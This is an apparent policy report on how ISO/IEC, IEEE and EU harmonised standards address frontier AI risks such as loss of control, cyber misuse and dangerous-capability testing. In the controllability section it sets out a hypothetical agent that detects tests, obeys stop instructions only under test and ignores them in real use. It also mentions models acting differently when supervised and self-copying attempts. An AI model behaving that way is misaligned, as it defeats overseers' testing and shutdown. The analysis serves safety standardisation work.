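Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covered Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers, as well as Amazon Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. In January 2025 Anthropic announced an accredited certificate for its AI management system, issued by the audit firm Schellman. Microsoft followed in 2025 with a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Other developers may also hold certificates, and a certificate's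 scope can change as the company adds products.

Amazon and Microsoft described their certificates as covering particular products. A bank that buys Copilot learns from Microsoft's certificate that an auditor has checked the management of that service, but it learns little about how Microsoft, or a supplier such as OpenAI, decides whether to train a more capable model. Anthropic described its certificate as covering the company's management system, which is broader, but Anthropic still sets the criteria inside that system.

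Amazon and Anthropic obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in mid-2025, so their auditors had no published standard specific to AI certification. Such certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, so auditors will apply the newer rules at renewal or earlier.

### Where the texts fall on the coverage scale

ISO 31000 and its relatives reach frontier risks mostly through general wording, which is step 2 of the five-step scale.

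| Text | Type | Coverage of the five frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Guidance for any organisation | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for a management system | Step 2, but step 3 for harmful manipulation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on impact assessment | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | Step 1 |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Guidance for standards writers | Step 2 |

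Harmful manipulation is the exception because Annex B of 42001 mentions the use of AI to influence elections and create misinformation that can lead to unrest. It also says that organisations should analyse how people can misuse their systems. This advice is close to step 4, but it concerns misuse in general and does not explain how to assess or limit manipulation.

Cyber offence stays at step 2 because the security threats named in ISO/IEC 42001 are attacks on an AI system, not attacks by a model on other people's computers. They include data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs).

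### The case for general standards

Defenders of these texts can reply that a process standard belongs at step 2. ISO 31000 mentions neither earthquakes nor embezzlement, yet companies use it to manage both. A standard that listed pathogens and cyberattacks would soon be out of date, and companies might treat the list as complete. General wording already covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, and the duty to reassess after significant changes applies to each new model.

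Making a company write its decisions down also has some value. In the example, a named group of managers at Birch had to approve a release with an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Some managers would refuse to sign. If they did sign and an outbreak followed, the record could be used as evidence in court.

Ziosi and colleagues object that the existing AI risk standards primarily address narrow systems. This fairly describes their origins, and the text of 42001 reflects it by relying heavily on a system's "intended use" and the context of its deployment. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them chosen by customers. Still, nothing in the clauses excludes such a model, and the duty to consider foreseeable misuse fits it well.

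The defence is weaker on who sets the limits. In most industries a management-system standard is only one layer of oversight. Annex D of the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends combining it with sector standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. Device makers also use ISO 14971, a risk-management standard that, like 42001, lets the manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But for higher-risk devices, a regulator or an independent body examines the evidence before the product goes on sale and can refuse approval. This check makes it much safer to let manufacturers set their own criteria. A certifier working to 42001 has no comparable power over the release of a frontier model.

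## Loss of control in ISO/IEC and IEEE standards

Long before language models existed, engineers fitted dangerous machines with emergency stops and limits on speed and force, and developed methods for checking that these safeguards work. Several ISO/IEC and IEEE texts extend these methods to AI. They come closer to addressing loss of control than the management standards do because they deal with the system itself. However, they take their examples from vehicles, robots and credit scoring, while the EU's code of practice names loss of control as a risk of the most capable models.

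Two invented cases help to test how far they reach:

- **The robot.** A warehouse arm stacks boxes using a camera and a neural network. When it meets a damaged box, it must stop and hand control to an operator, who moves the arm with a handheld controller.
- **The agent.** A company uses a language-model agent to write and deploy software on its servers. The agent can usually tell a test from real work. It obeys every stop instruction in tests but ignores some of them during real tasks.

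### Controllability in TS 8200

SC 42's main text on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024). Controllability is the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. The controller is an authorised human or "another external agent", which can be software. The controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a function that receives signals.

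ISO/IEC require that a controllable system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and that it can accept and execute instructions that change its state.

A state is a stage of operation. The robot might have four states: stacking, paused, under manual control and stopped. Designers should make each state observable, make it last long enough to test, and define the operations that lead to it. A controller can observe the state by requesting internal values, receiving signals or watching what the machine physically does.

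A safe state is different from a working one. In one example from TS 8200, an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan because it misjudged the risk of default has failed but is not in an unsafe state. A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be unsafe. Uncertain states also count as unsafe.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer takes time and effort, and there may be uncertainty on both sides. For example, a warehouse operator taking over a robot arm may not know where it was heading, and the robot may be unable to tell whether the operator is ready. ISO/IEC want designers to remove or reduce this uncertainty. If a change of state fails, a reset may return the system to its earlier state, but some effects on the outside world are irreversible.

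TS 8200 also covers how to check that control works. Verification includes functional tests, such as whether the arm stops when the operator presses the button, and non-functional tests, such as how quickly it stops. Validation is a separate process and can be retrospective. Annexes give sample documentation for both.

### Which assumptions hold for the robot and the agent

This approach makes several assumptions about the system and the person in charge. Most hold for the robot but not for the agent.

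| Assumption | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can identify the states that matter | Holds: the arm has a few known modes | Fails: its plans and intermediate goals have no fixed list |
| The system shows its state accurately | Holds: sensors measure position and speed | Doubtful: its account of its work may be incomplete or false |
| The controller can see when to intervene | Holds: a trained operator watches one arm | Doubtful: one person may oversee many fast agents |
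| The system carries out instructions | Holds: a relay cuts power to the motors | Fails if the instruction is only a message to the agent |
| A safe state is within reach | Holds: the arm stands still | Partly holds: stopping it does not undo code it has deployed |
| Tests predict behaviour in use | Holds: the relay works the same way in both | Fails: the agent behaves differently when it detects a test |

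The robot passes because its stop does not depend on its neural network. ISO/IEC acknowledge that designers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist.

The last assumption matters most for certification. Suppose a system obeys all 300 stop instructions in a test. If the tests represent normal use, its failure rate is below about 1% (3/300) with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. This inference is reasonable for the robot's relay.

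Now suppose the agent recognises 99% of tests and obeys in all of those, but ignores half of all stop instructions when it believes the task is real. Its failure rate in tests is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%

and the chance that it passes all 300 tests is 0.995^300, or about 22%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in use is 50%. Running thousands more tests of the same kind would reveal some failures, but the tester would still estimate a rate of about 0.5%. Records from real use would be better evidence, though they come only after deployment.

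The wording of TS 8200 also fits the agent poorly. It defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Causes include interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems. The agent can receive the instruction and could execute it, but does not, so on a strict reading it is unsafe but not out of control. TS 8200 has no term for a system that conceals its state or behaves differently under test.

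### Functional safety and its limits on AI

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A light barrier that stops a robot when someone enters its work area performs a safety function. *AI at work* (2021) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard in this field, from which more specific machinery standards derive.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years). Testing alone can hardly demonstrate this. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours (some 340 years) of operation without a failure, or more than three years with 100 identical units running at once. Engineers therefore also need a design they can understand and check.

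Neural networks rarely offer such a design. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. Standards for railway software and machinery were similarly strict.

SC 42 examined the problem in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The report covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that conventional safety functions guard, and AI used to design safety functions. For functional safety, it defines risk in terms of harm, as Guide 51 does. Harm means physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment.

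Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* how engineers classify an AI system under TR 5469. The usage level runs from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions in a safety system, to D, where it cannot affect the safety function. The technology class depends on whether existing safety techniques are enough to develop and review the AI. They are enough in class I, partly enough in class II and not enough in class III.

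TR 5469 also suggests three architectures, which engineers can combine:

1. A backup without AI takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions.
2. A supervisor restricts the AI to a set of safe actions.
3. Several machine-learning components work in parallel, and the system combines their outputs or lets them vote.

Flehmig and colleagues applied the report to refuelling ships with hydrogen. One AI component estimates the size of a leak, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional controller shuts everything down if the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air. The controller may use the same sensors as the AI, but an AI error cannot disable it, which makes the AI a level D system.

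The same separation suits the robot. Its neural network can choose how to grip a box, while conventional circuits enforce a speed limit and operate the light barrier and emergency stop.

The three architectures transfer less well to the agent. A backup has to detect when to take over, which is hard when a harmful change to software can look like an ordinary one. A supervisor needs a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but deleting a database can be either maintenance or sabotage. Voting helps most when components fail independently, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. TR 5469 discusses malicious inputs from an outside attacker, which is a different problem from an AI that works against its safeguards.

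### TS 22440, the planned successor

SC 42 and IEC's functional-safety subcommittee, SC 65A, are jointly turning this work into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, argued that industries had difficulty adopting AI because general functional-safety standards did not fully address it.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. It covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard "a system using AI technology". That wording could more easily include an agent on a server than the wording of TR 5469, which refers to AI-controlled equipment. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will contain guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will give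 examples.

The specification, TS 22440, was still a draft this autumn. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) had scheduled that ballot and the next one for the 12 months to September 2026. It allowed up to 36 months for publication, after which the group may discuss making the specification a full International Standard.

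Kindermann (2025), who leads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the debate among safety engineers in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He expected that if he used AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He thought he might one day have to explain instead why he had not used AI that could have prevented an accident. In this debate, AI is mainly a component that might fail or might save lives, and whether it would accept correction is not at issue.

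### IEEE 7009 and the missing AGI chapter

A fail-safe machine moves to a safe condition when something goes wrong, like a lift whose brake clamps when the power fails. IEEE (2024) published IEEE 7009 to provide methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE's original scope for the project included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely. According to Wallace's *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, the working group drew partly on a collection of published research, which it released alongside the standard.

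IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and expected to finish it in late 2019, but did not publish the standard until July 2024.

IEEE 7009 suits a robot arm well. If its camera fails, the arm can stop and wait for the operator. For an AI agent, designers would first have to decide what counts as a failure. A lost network connection is obvious, but it is harder to detect that an agent is ignoring a stop instruction while otherwise working normally. In that case, a mechanism that waits for an error signal may never activate.

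IEEE once addressed more capable systems directly. IEEE 7009 belongs to an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which also produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of recommendations. The public drafts of December 2016 and December 2017 had a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In that chapter, *Ethically Aligned Design* warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety later may be difficult.

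The finished first edition, published in March 2019, has no such chapter. IEEE also dropped the draft chapters on autonomous weapons and mixed reality, so it did not single out advanced AI. Because the chapter was never part of a standard, its removal did not cancel any requirement.

IEEE's fail-safe group has since started another project, P7009.1, which IEEE approved in November 2024. Because it comes from that group, the project is likely to include more work on fail-safe design, but it may not cover general-purpose agents.

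### Observation, override and shutdown for general-purpose agents

A safety engineer could reply that the agent case shows bad engineering, not a flaw in the principles. The robot's stop works because it bypasses the neural network, and an agent's stop can do the same. The operator can switch off the server, revoke the agent's passwords or cut its network connection. The server can also keep its own log of the agent's actions, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

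ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it, and states that an AI system does not control itself. This arrangement does not require the system doing the AI work to cooperate with the controls.

Some of the evidence that safety engineers want can also be measured for agents. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) offers the rate of unsafe actions, interruptibility and "confirmation-gating" (asking for approval before taking certain actions) as evidence for functional-safety analysis. These measures are useful but will mislead if the agent recognises the tests.

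The reply is persuasive about how to stop an agent. Developers may train models to accept correction, but they would still need a way to shut a model down if the training failed. The reply is less persuasive about when to stop an agent. An operator can see a robot arm swinging towards a person, but an agent that inserts a subtle flaw into software may appear to be doing its job. An external stop also works only while the agent runs on machines that the operator controls. If a company depends on the agent, shutting it down may be expensive enough that managers hesitate.

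The existing principles therefore look like a sound base that needs additions for agents. SC 42 could extend the definition of an out-of-control state to systems that can follow an instruction but do not. It could also require a shutdown route that does not depend on the model's compliance. An auditor could check that requirement, but a verifiable requirement for tests that an agent cannot recognise as tests would be much harder to write.

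### Coverage of the two cases

On the five-step scale, the texts deal more directly with a failed stop or handover than with an agent that resists correction.

| Text | Status | Failed stop or handover | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Published April 2024 | Step 4, arguably 5 | Step 2 |
| TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Step 4 | Step 2 at most |
| TS 22440-1 | Draft | Step 5 if its requirements are verifiable | Step 2 at most |
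| IEEE 7009 | Published July 2024 | At least step 4 | Step 2 |

TS 8200 is mainly guidance, but it has a clause on controllability requirements, so it arguably reaches step 5. TR 5469 cannot go above step 4 because it is a technical report. Its definition of harm also excludes an agent that copies itself to another server without injuring anyone or damaging property or the environment. The dropped chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* offered guidance on unintended behaviour in advanced AI. That would be step 4, but the chapter appeared only in a draft of the book.

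In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed a "potential AGI related topic" for its working group on computational approaches, with work to begin in five years or more. The committee has since started a study of AI model safety.

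## Dangerous capabilities in testing and incident standards

Developers check models for dangerous capabilities mainly by testing them before release and watching for incidents afterwards. SC 42 is writing standards for both, and IEEE has approved a standard for evaluating large models.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation has to settle

Most software tests check whether a product does what it should. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something its developer would rather it could not, so a high score is bad news. The people who design one have to settle five things:

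- The threat: who might cause the harm, to whom, and which step the model would make easier.
- The task: something testers can safely run and score in place of that step. They cannot ask a novice to grow a pathogen, so they may ask the model to troubleshoot a harmless laboratory procedure.
- The effort testers make to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail with a plain prompt but succeed with better tools, more attempts or extra training.
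- The human baseline: how well people do without the model.
- The result that counts as a warning, preferably chosen before the test.

Elicitation alone can change the picture. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and an attacker can make ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Both percentages describe the same model on the same task.

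Testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but the model may still have the ability, and someone who steals the model may be able to train the refusals away.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI

A joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee for software and systems engineering, is writing the 42119 series on testing AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025), a technical specification in that series, applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. The specialist tests cover data quality and the AI model, and nothing in the scope or the list of clauses indicates that the specification addresses severe misuse. Testers could still use the process to check whether a system helps with hacking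 if they listed that as a risk.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will offer guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's weaknesses. Its scope includes identifying risks and "attack vectors" for every type of AI system, but it does not mention any specific danger.

Part 8 comes closest to the tests that frontier developers run. Its registered title, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI", but people involved in the project usually describe it differently. Singapore proposed it, and IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as a standard for benchmarking and red teaming. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also used the number 42119-8 for a different project,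 on machine-learning systems that keep learning after release, in a business plan circulated on 22 September 2025. According to DIN, the current Part 8 project had started ten days earlier.

ISO lists Part 8 as a technical specification with a working draft, so it may contain requirements. In the proposal, ISO/IEC include safety in quality assessment and name the risks as hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. They want red teaming to uncover "potential for misuse", but don't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

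The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. This suits tests of safeguards, which check whether a user can talk a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It suits capability tests less well, because testers may need to retrain a model to find the most it can do. The proposal's examples of use, such as chatbots, summaries and code generation, also fit agents poorly. An agent that attacks a network reads and writes text, but much of the danger comes from the tools it operates.

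Part 8's editor may push it closer to frontier risks. He is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, including how frontier models could worsen cyberattacks, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). But an editor drafts what the group agrees on, so he cannot add a pathogen test by himself.

### Guidance on the risks of generative AI

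SC 42's most direct reference to catastrophic misuse is in TS 25568, a separate project on generative AI. China's national standards body, SAC, proposed it in *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), with an Alibaba employee as project leader. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for them.

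ISO/IEC's outline of the guidance lists objectives for developers and users to consider, including "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". This objective covers easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with hacking, malware and phishing. The drafters add that generative AI can already find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Another clause covers manipulation that exploits human weaknesses.

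The outline also includes loss of control, which it calls "uncontrollable model autonomy". Its example is a model that learns to act differently when people are supervising it, much like the software agent that obeys stop instructions only in tests. Automated AI research is the only one of the five frontier risks that the outline doesn't clearly mention, although it gives "self-iteration" as a possible cause of uncontrollable autonomy.

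Naming these risks puts the outline at step 3 of the coverage scale. The clauses on analysing, treating and controlling each risk would have raised it to step 4, but they had headings and no text. Some of the wording was also rough. For example, one requirement reads "Generated knowledge shall fully consider" its effects on society, which assigns the duty to the knowledge rather than to anyone who could carry it out.

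The outline's division of responsibility matters more. It assigns malicious use to AI providers and regulators, on the grounds that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model. That is sensible for blocking accounts, but a frontier developer can test for dangerous capabilities before any provider has a product to monitor. The outline does make foundation model developers partly responsible for risks that arise in training.

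China's standards body planned a committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. According to ISO/IEC, the committee-draft stage began on 8 May 2026, almost nine months late. The same delay would move publication to about October 2027. Drafters have had two years since the outline to fill in or change the clauses.

Two other SC 42 projects are less specific. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* covers only how to measure and judge the quality of a system's output. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* is a proposal that would cover testing, bias and risk management, and its ballot closed in December 2025.

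### IEEE standards for evaluating large models

IEEE approved its *Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* in September 2025, a little over two years after starting the project. The standard specifies the tasks that large models can support, with metrics and requirements for evaluating them. The standard's description is about performance and does not mention misuse.

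A second project, IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, includes safety alongside "versatility, intelligence, efficiency". It arranges evaluation by capability, task and metric, and a tester could add hacking as a capability. But in a framework for comparing products, a higher capability score normally counts in a model's favour, so testers would have to treat a higher hacking score as worse.

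IEEE's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence* mainly addresses the safety of the person using the chatbot, including ways to escalate a crisis. The risk is different when a user asks for help with an attack, because the potential victims are other people. The AI Standards Hub catalogue also lists an IEEE project on criteria for measuring the capabilities of foundation models, with no hazard mentioned in its short description.

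### Data elements for incident reports

Incidents can reveal dangers that tests missed, if people report them in a comparable form. SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 25870 to provide one. The project began with OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which the OECD asked SC 42 to turn into an international standard. The original proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, warned that countries would otherwise develop incompatible systems that would be hard to align later.

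The project now has a more modest title, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of workshop slides, the project's editor, Michael Garris, says the working draft has 36 data elements, up from 29 in the OECD framework. The largest group describes the incident and the harm, while others cover the AI system, the analysis and administrative details. The target date is 19 October 2027.

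The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". A note includes near misses, and harm can occur at any point in the system's life cycle. An agent's attempt to copy itself out of a developer's laboratory should therefore count even if a firewall stops it. It is less clear whether a test showing that a model could help with a pathogen would count, because the test reveals a dangerous capability but nothing has gone wrong.

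A developer could conform to ISO/IEC 25870 without reporting either event, because the standard will not specify who must report, to whom, or how serious an incident has to be. Those rules are harder to agree on than a shared format. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that published proposals differ, and even conflict, in their design and policy goals. A shared format leaves those choices to law. Garris's team has compared the format's data elements with the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, so the format could serve both.

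### Which texts name severe misuse

| Text | Status | Coverage of severe misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Working draft | Step 2 in the proposal |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Committee draft | Step 3 in the 2024 outline |
| ISO/IEC 25590, on output quality | In development | Step 1 |
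| ISO/IEC 26200, on language models | Proposal | Step 2 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Working draft | Step 2 |
| IEEE 3378 | Approved September 2025 | Step 1 |
| IEEE P3419, on language models | In development | Step 2 |
| IEEE P3953, on chatbots | In development | Step 1 |

### A test of help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps people with basic computing skills break into a company's network. It recruits 100 volunteers, gives each of them eight hours to enter a simulated network, and lets half of them use the model. Of the 50 volunteers with the model, 15 succeed (30%), compared with 5 of the 50 without it (10%).

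The model appears to add 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

20 ± 1.96 × √(10 × 90/50 + 30 × 70/50) ≈ 20 ± 15 points

or between 5 and 35 points.

The model passes if the developer has decided that only an estimate of 25 points or more is a warning, but the same data are a warning if it has decided to act whenever the interval includes 25. The choice of volunteers matters as much, because among professional hackers, 45 of 50 might succeed in each group, and the model would seem to add nothing.

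A general testing standard could control some of this.

| Element | What the standard can fix | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A written description of attacker, target and harm before testing starts | Which attackers and targets to consider |
| Task | An isolated network, a scoring rule, and a check that the model has not seen the answers | The network and its weaknesses |
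| Elicitation | A record of tools, attempts, time and safeguards | How much effort is enough |
| Human baseline | A comparison group working under the same conditions | Whom to recruit, and how many |
| Warning result | A decision rule chosen in advance, and a reported margin of error | The number, and how cautious to be |

An auditor could check every entry in the middle column. With those entries, the auditor could detect that a developer chose its warning level after seeing the results, but not that it chose a lenient level at the start. At present, developers usually take the level from their own safety policies.

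The proposal for Part 8 covers less than the middle column. It concentrates on red teaming and benchmarking, which do not include trials with volunteers, though the proposal's wording leaves room for other methods.

### Whether to standardise the tests or the method

Some people object that AI tests go out of date too quickly for standards to be useful, and cyber tests are good evidence for this. When researchers at Stanford released Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without hints. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of the tasks it was given, with up to 30 attempts at each. The two set-ups differ, but a benchmark that almost every new model passes no longer shows which models are more dangerous. An international standard can take three years to write, so one that specified those tasks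 in 2024 might not be published until 2027.

Published test questions can end up in training data, and publishing a good test of whether a model can help with weapons may itself reveal dangerous information.

The usual reply is that a committee can standardise the method without specifying the tests. ISO and IEC already do this for laboratories in ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for a laboratory's competence, including how it validates its methods and estimates uncertainty, but doesn't list the substances it must test for. Part 8 takes a similar approach. Under the proposal, it would cover what an assessment should address and how, but would not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Rules of this kind should remain useful for many generations of models. The requirement to record the number of attempts, for example, was as useful for GPT-4 as it is now.

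The reply answers the objection about speed, but it sacrifices some of what Part 8's supporters want. Singapore expects the standard to make results more comparable, which is possible only if developers use at least some of the same tasks. Two developers that follow the same method with different networks and volunteers will produce well-documented results that nobody can rank.

A standard could keep its tests current by referring to a separate collection of them. ISO and IEC allow undated references, which always point to the latest edition of the cited document, so another body could replace old tasks without reopening the standard. This would work for many quality and bias tests, but it would be harder for tests involving cyberattacks and pathogens, because those tasks have to stay secret and a normative reference is supposed to be available to readers. A government safety institute or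 another trusted body would have to hold the secret tasks and run the tests itself.

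## What the European harmonised standards cover

The standards that JTC 21 is writing are for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and they treat a frontier model as a component that someone else supplies. In Europe, though, the presumption of conformity would make a harmonised standard one of the strongest ways to set rules for testing frontier models.

### From request to presumption of conformity

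The AI Act states results, such as an acceptable level of remaining risk, and leaves the engineering detail to standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the process into six steps:

1. The Commission drafts a request, consults the standards bodies and others, and gets the approval of EU governments' representatives. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request but usually accept, even if they doubt that they can meet the deadline.
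2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the standard. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry and vote on it.
4. National bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

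Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may settle a dispute by deleting the disputed passage, so the resulting standard may not cover everything the Commission asked for. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any requirements it leaves out.

Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and can object early if a draft departs from the Act. If standards are late, Article 41 lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" in the meantime.

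### The ten subjects requested

The Commission adopted its first request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In June 2025 it issued a second request, M/613, to reflect the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repeals M/593 and keeps its scope. The subjects are:

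| Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own, so the others have to cover it between them.

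All these articles concern high-risk AI systems, and neither request includes a standard on general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's in-house scientists, confirms that the original request excluded the Act's obligations for such models. The brief adds that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

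M/613 also limits how far drafters can draw on frontier research. The standards must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means accepted good practice and does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. Researchers are still revising many tests for dangerous capabilities, so a drafter who wanted to include one would have to argue that it was already accepted practice.

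The Act allows for standards beyond those covered by the two requests. Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that conform to cited harmonised standards. It also requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the obligations on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore request a standard on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. Pouget and colleagues call the standards now in preparation an initial batch and note that the Commission may later request others on different parts of the Act.

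In July 2026 the EU's digital omnibus law amended Article 40 of the AI Act. The Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product laws together (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This duty doesn't extend to general-purpose models.

### Why the ISO/IEC texts were not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting more of SC 42's standards. The Joint Research Centre objected mainly that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, if a bank's hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants, the harm to them matters under the Act even if it costs the bank nothing.

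The Joint Research Centre also objected that much of the ISO/IEC work is about how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. It added that many ISO/IEC texts contain only guidance, which cannot give a presumption of conformity, and that the existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

The main objection applies more to ISO 31000 than to ISO/IEC 42001, which already requires companies to assess the consequences for individuals and societies. The Joint Research Centre accepted that some clauses of 42001 were relevant and suggested that a European standard could refer to them. The brief does not state an official Commission position, but M/613 similarly rules out basing a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text unless that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. M/613 also defines risk in terms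 of harm, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does.

JTC 21's draft *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) follows this approach. According to its scope, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

The draft therefore changes whose harm counts but, like 42001, lets the company set the limit. Pouget and colleagues had expected this. Food-safety experts can set a maximum lead content because they have long experience with the products and can test samples in a laboratory. AI systems are too varied and too new for similar limits, so the standards will have to rely on expert judgement.

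### Delays and the October 2025 measures

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. The published text of M/613 sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted M/613. However, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21, gives August 2026. The slides attribute the delays to the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre had already reported that participants often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

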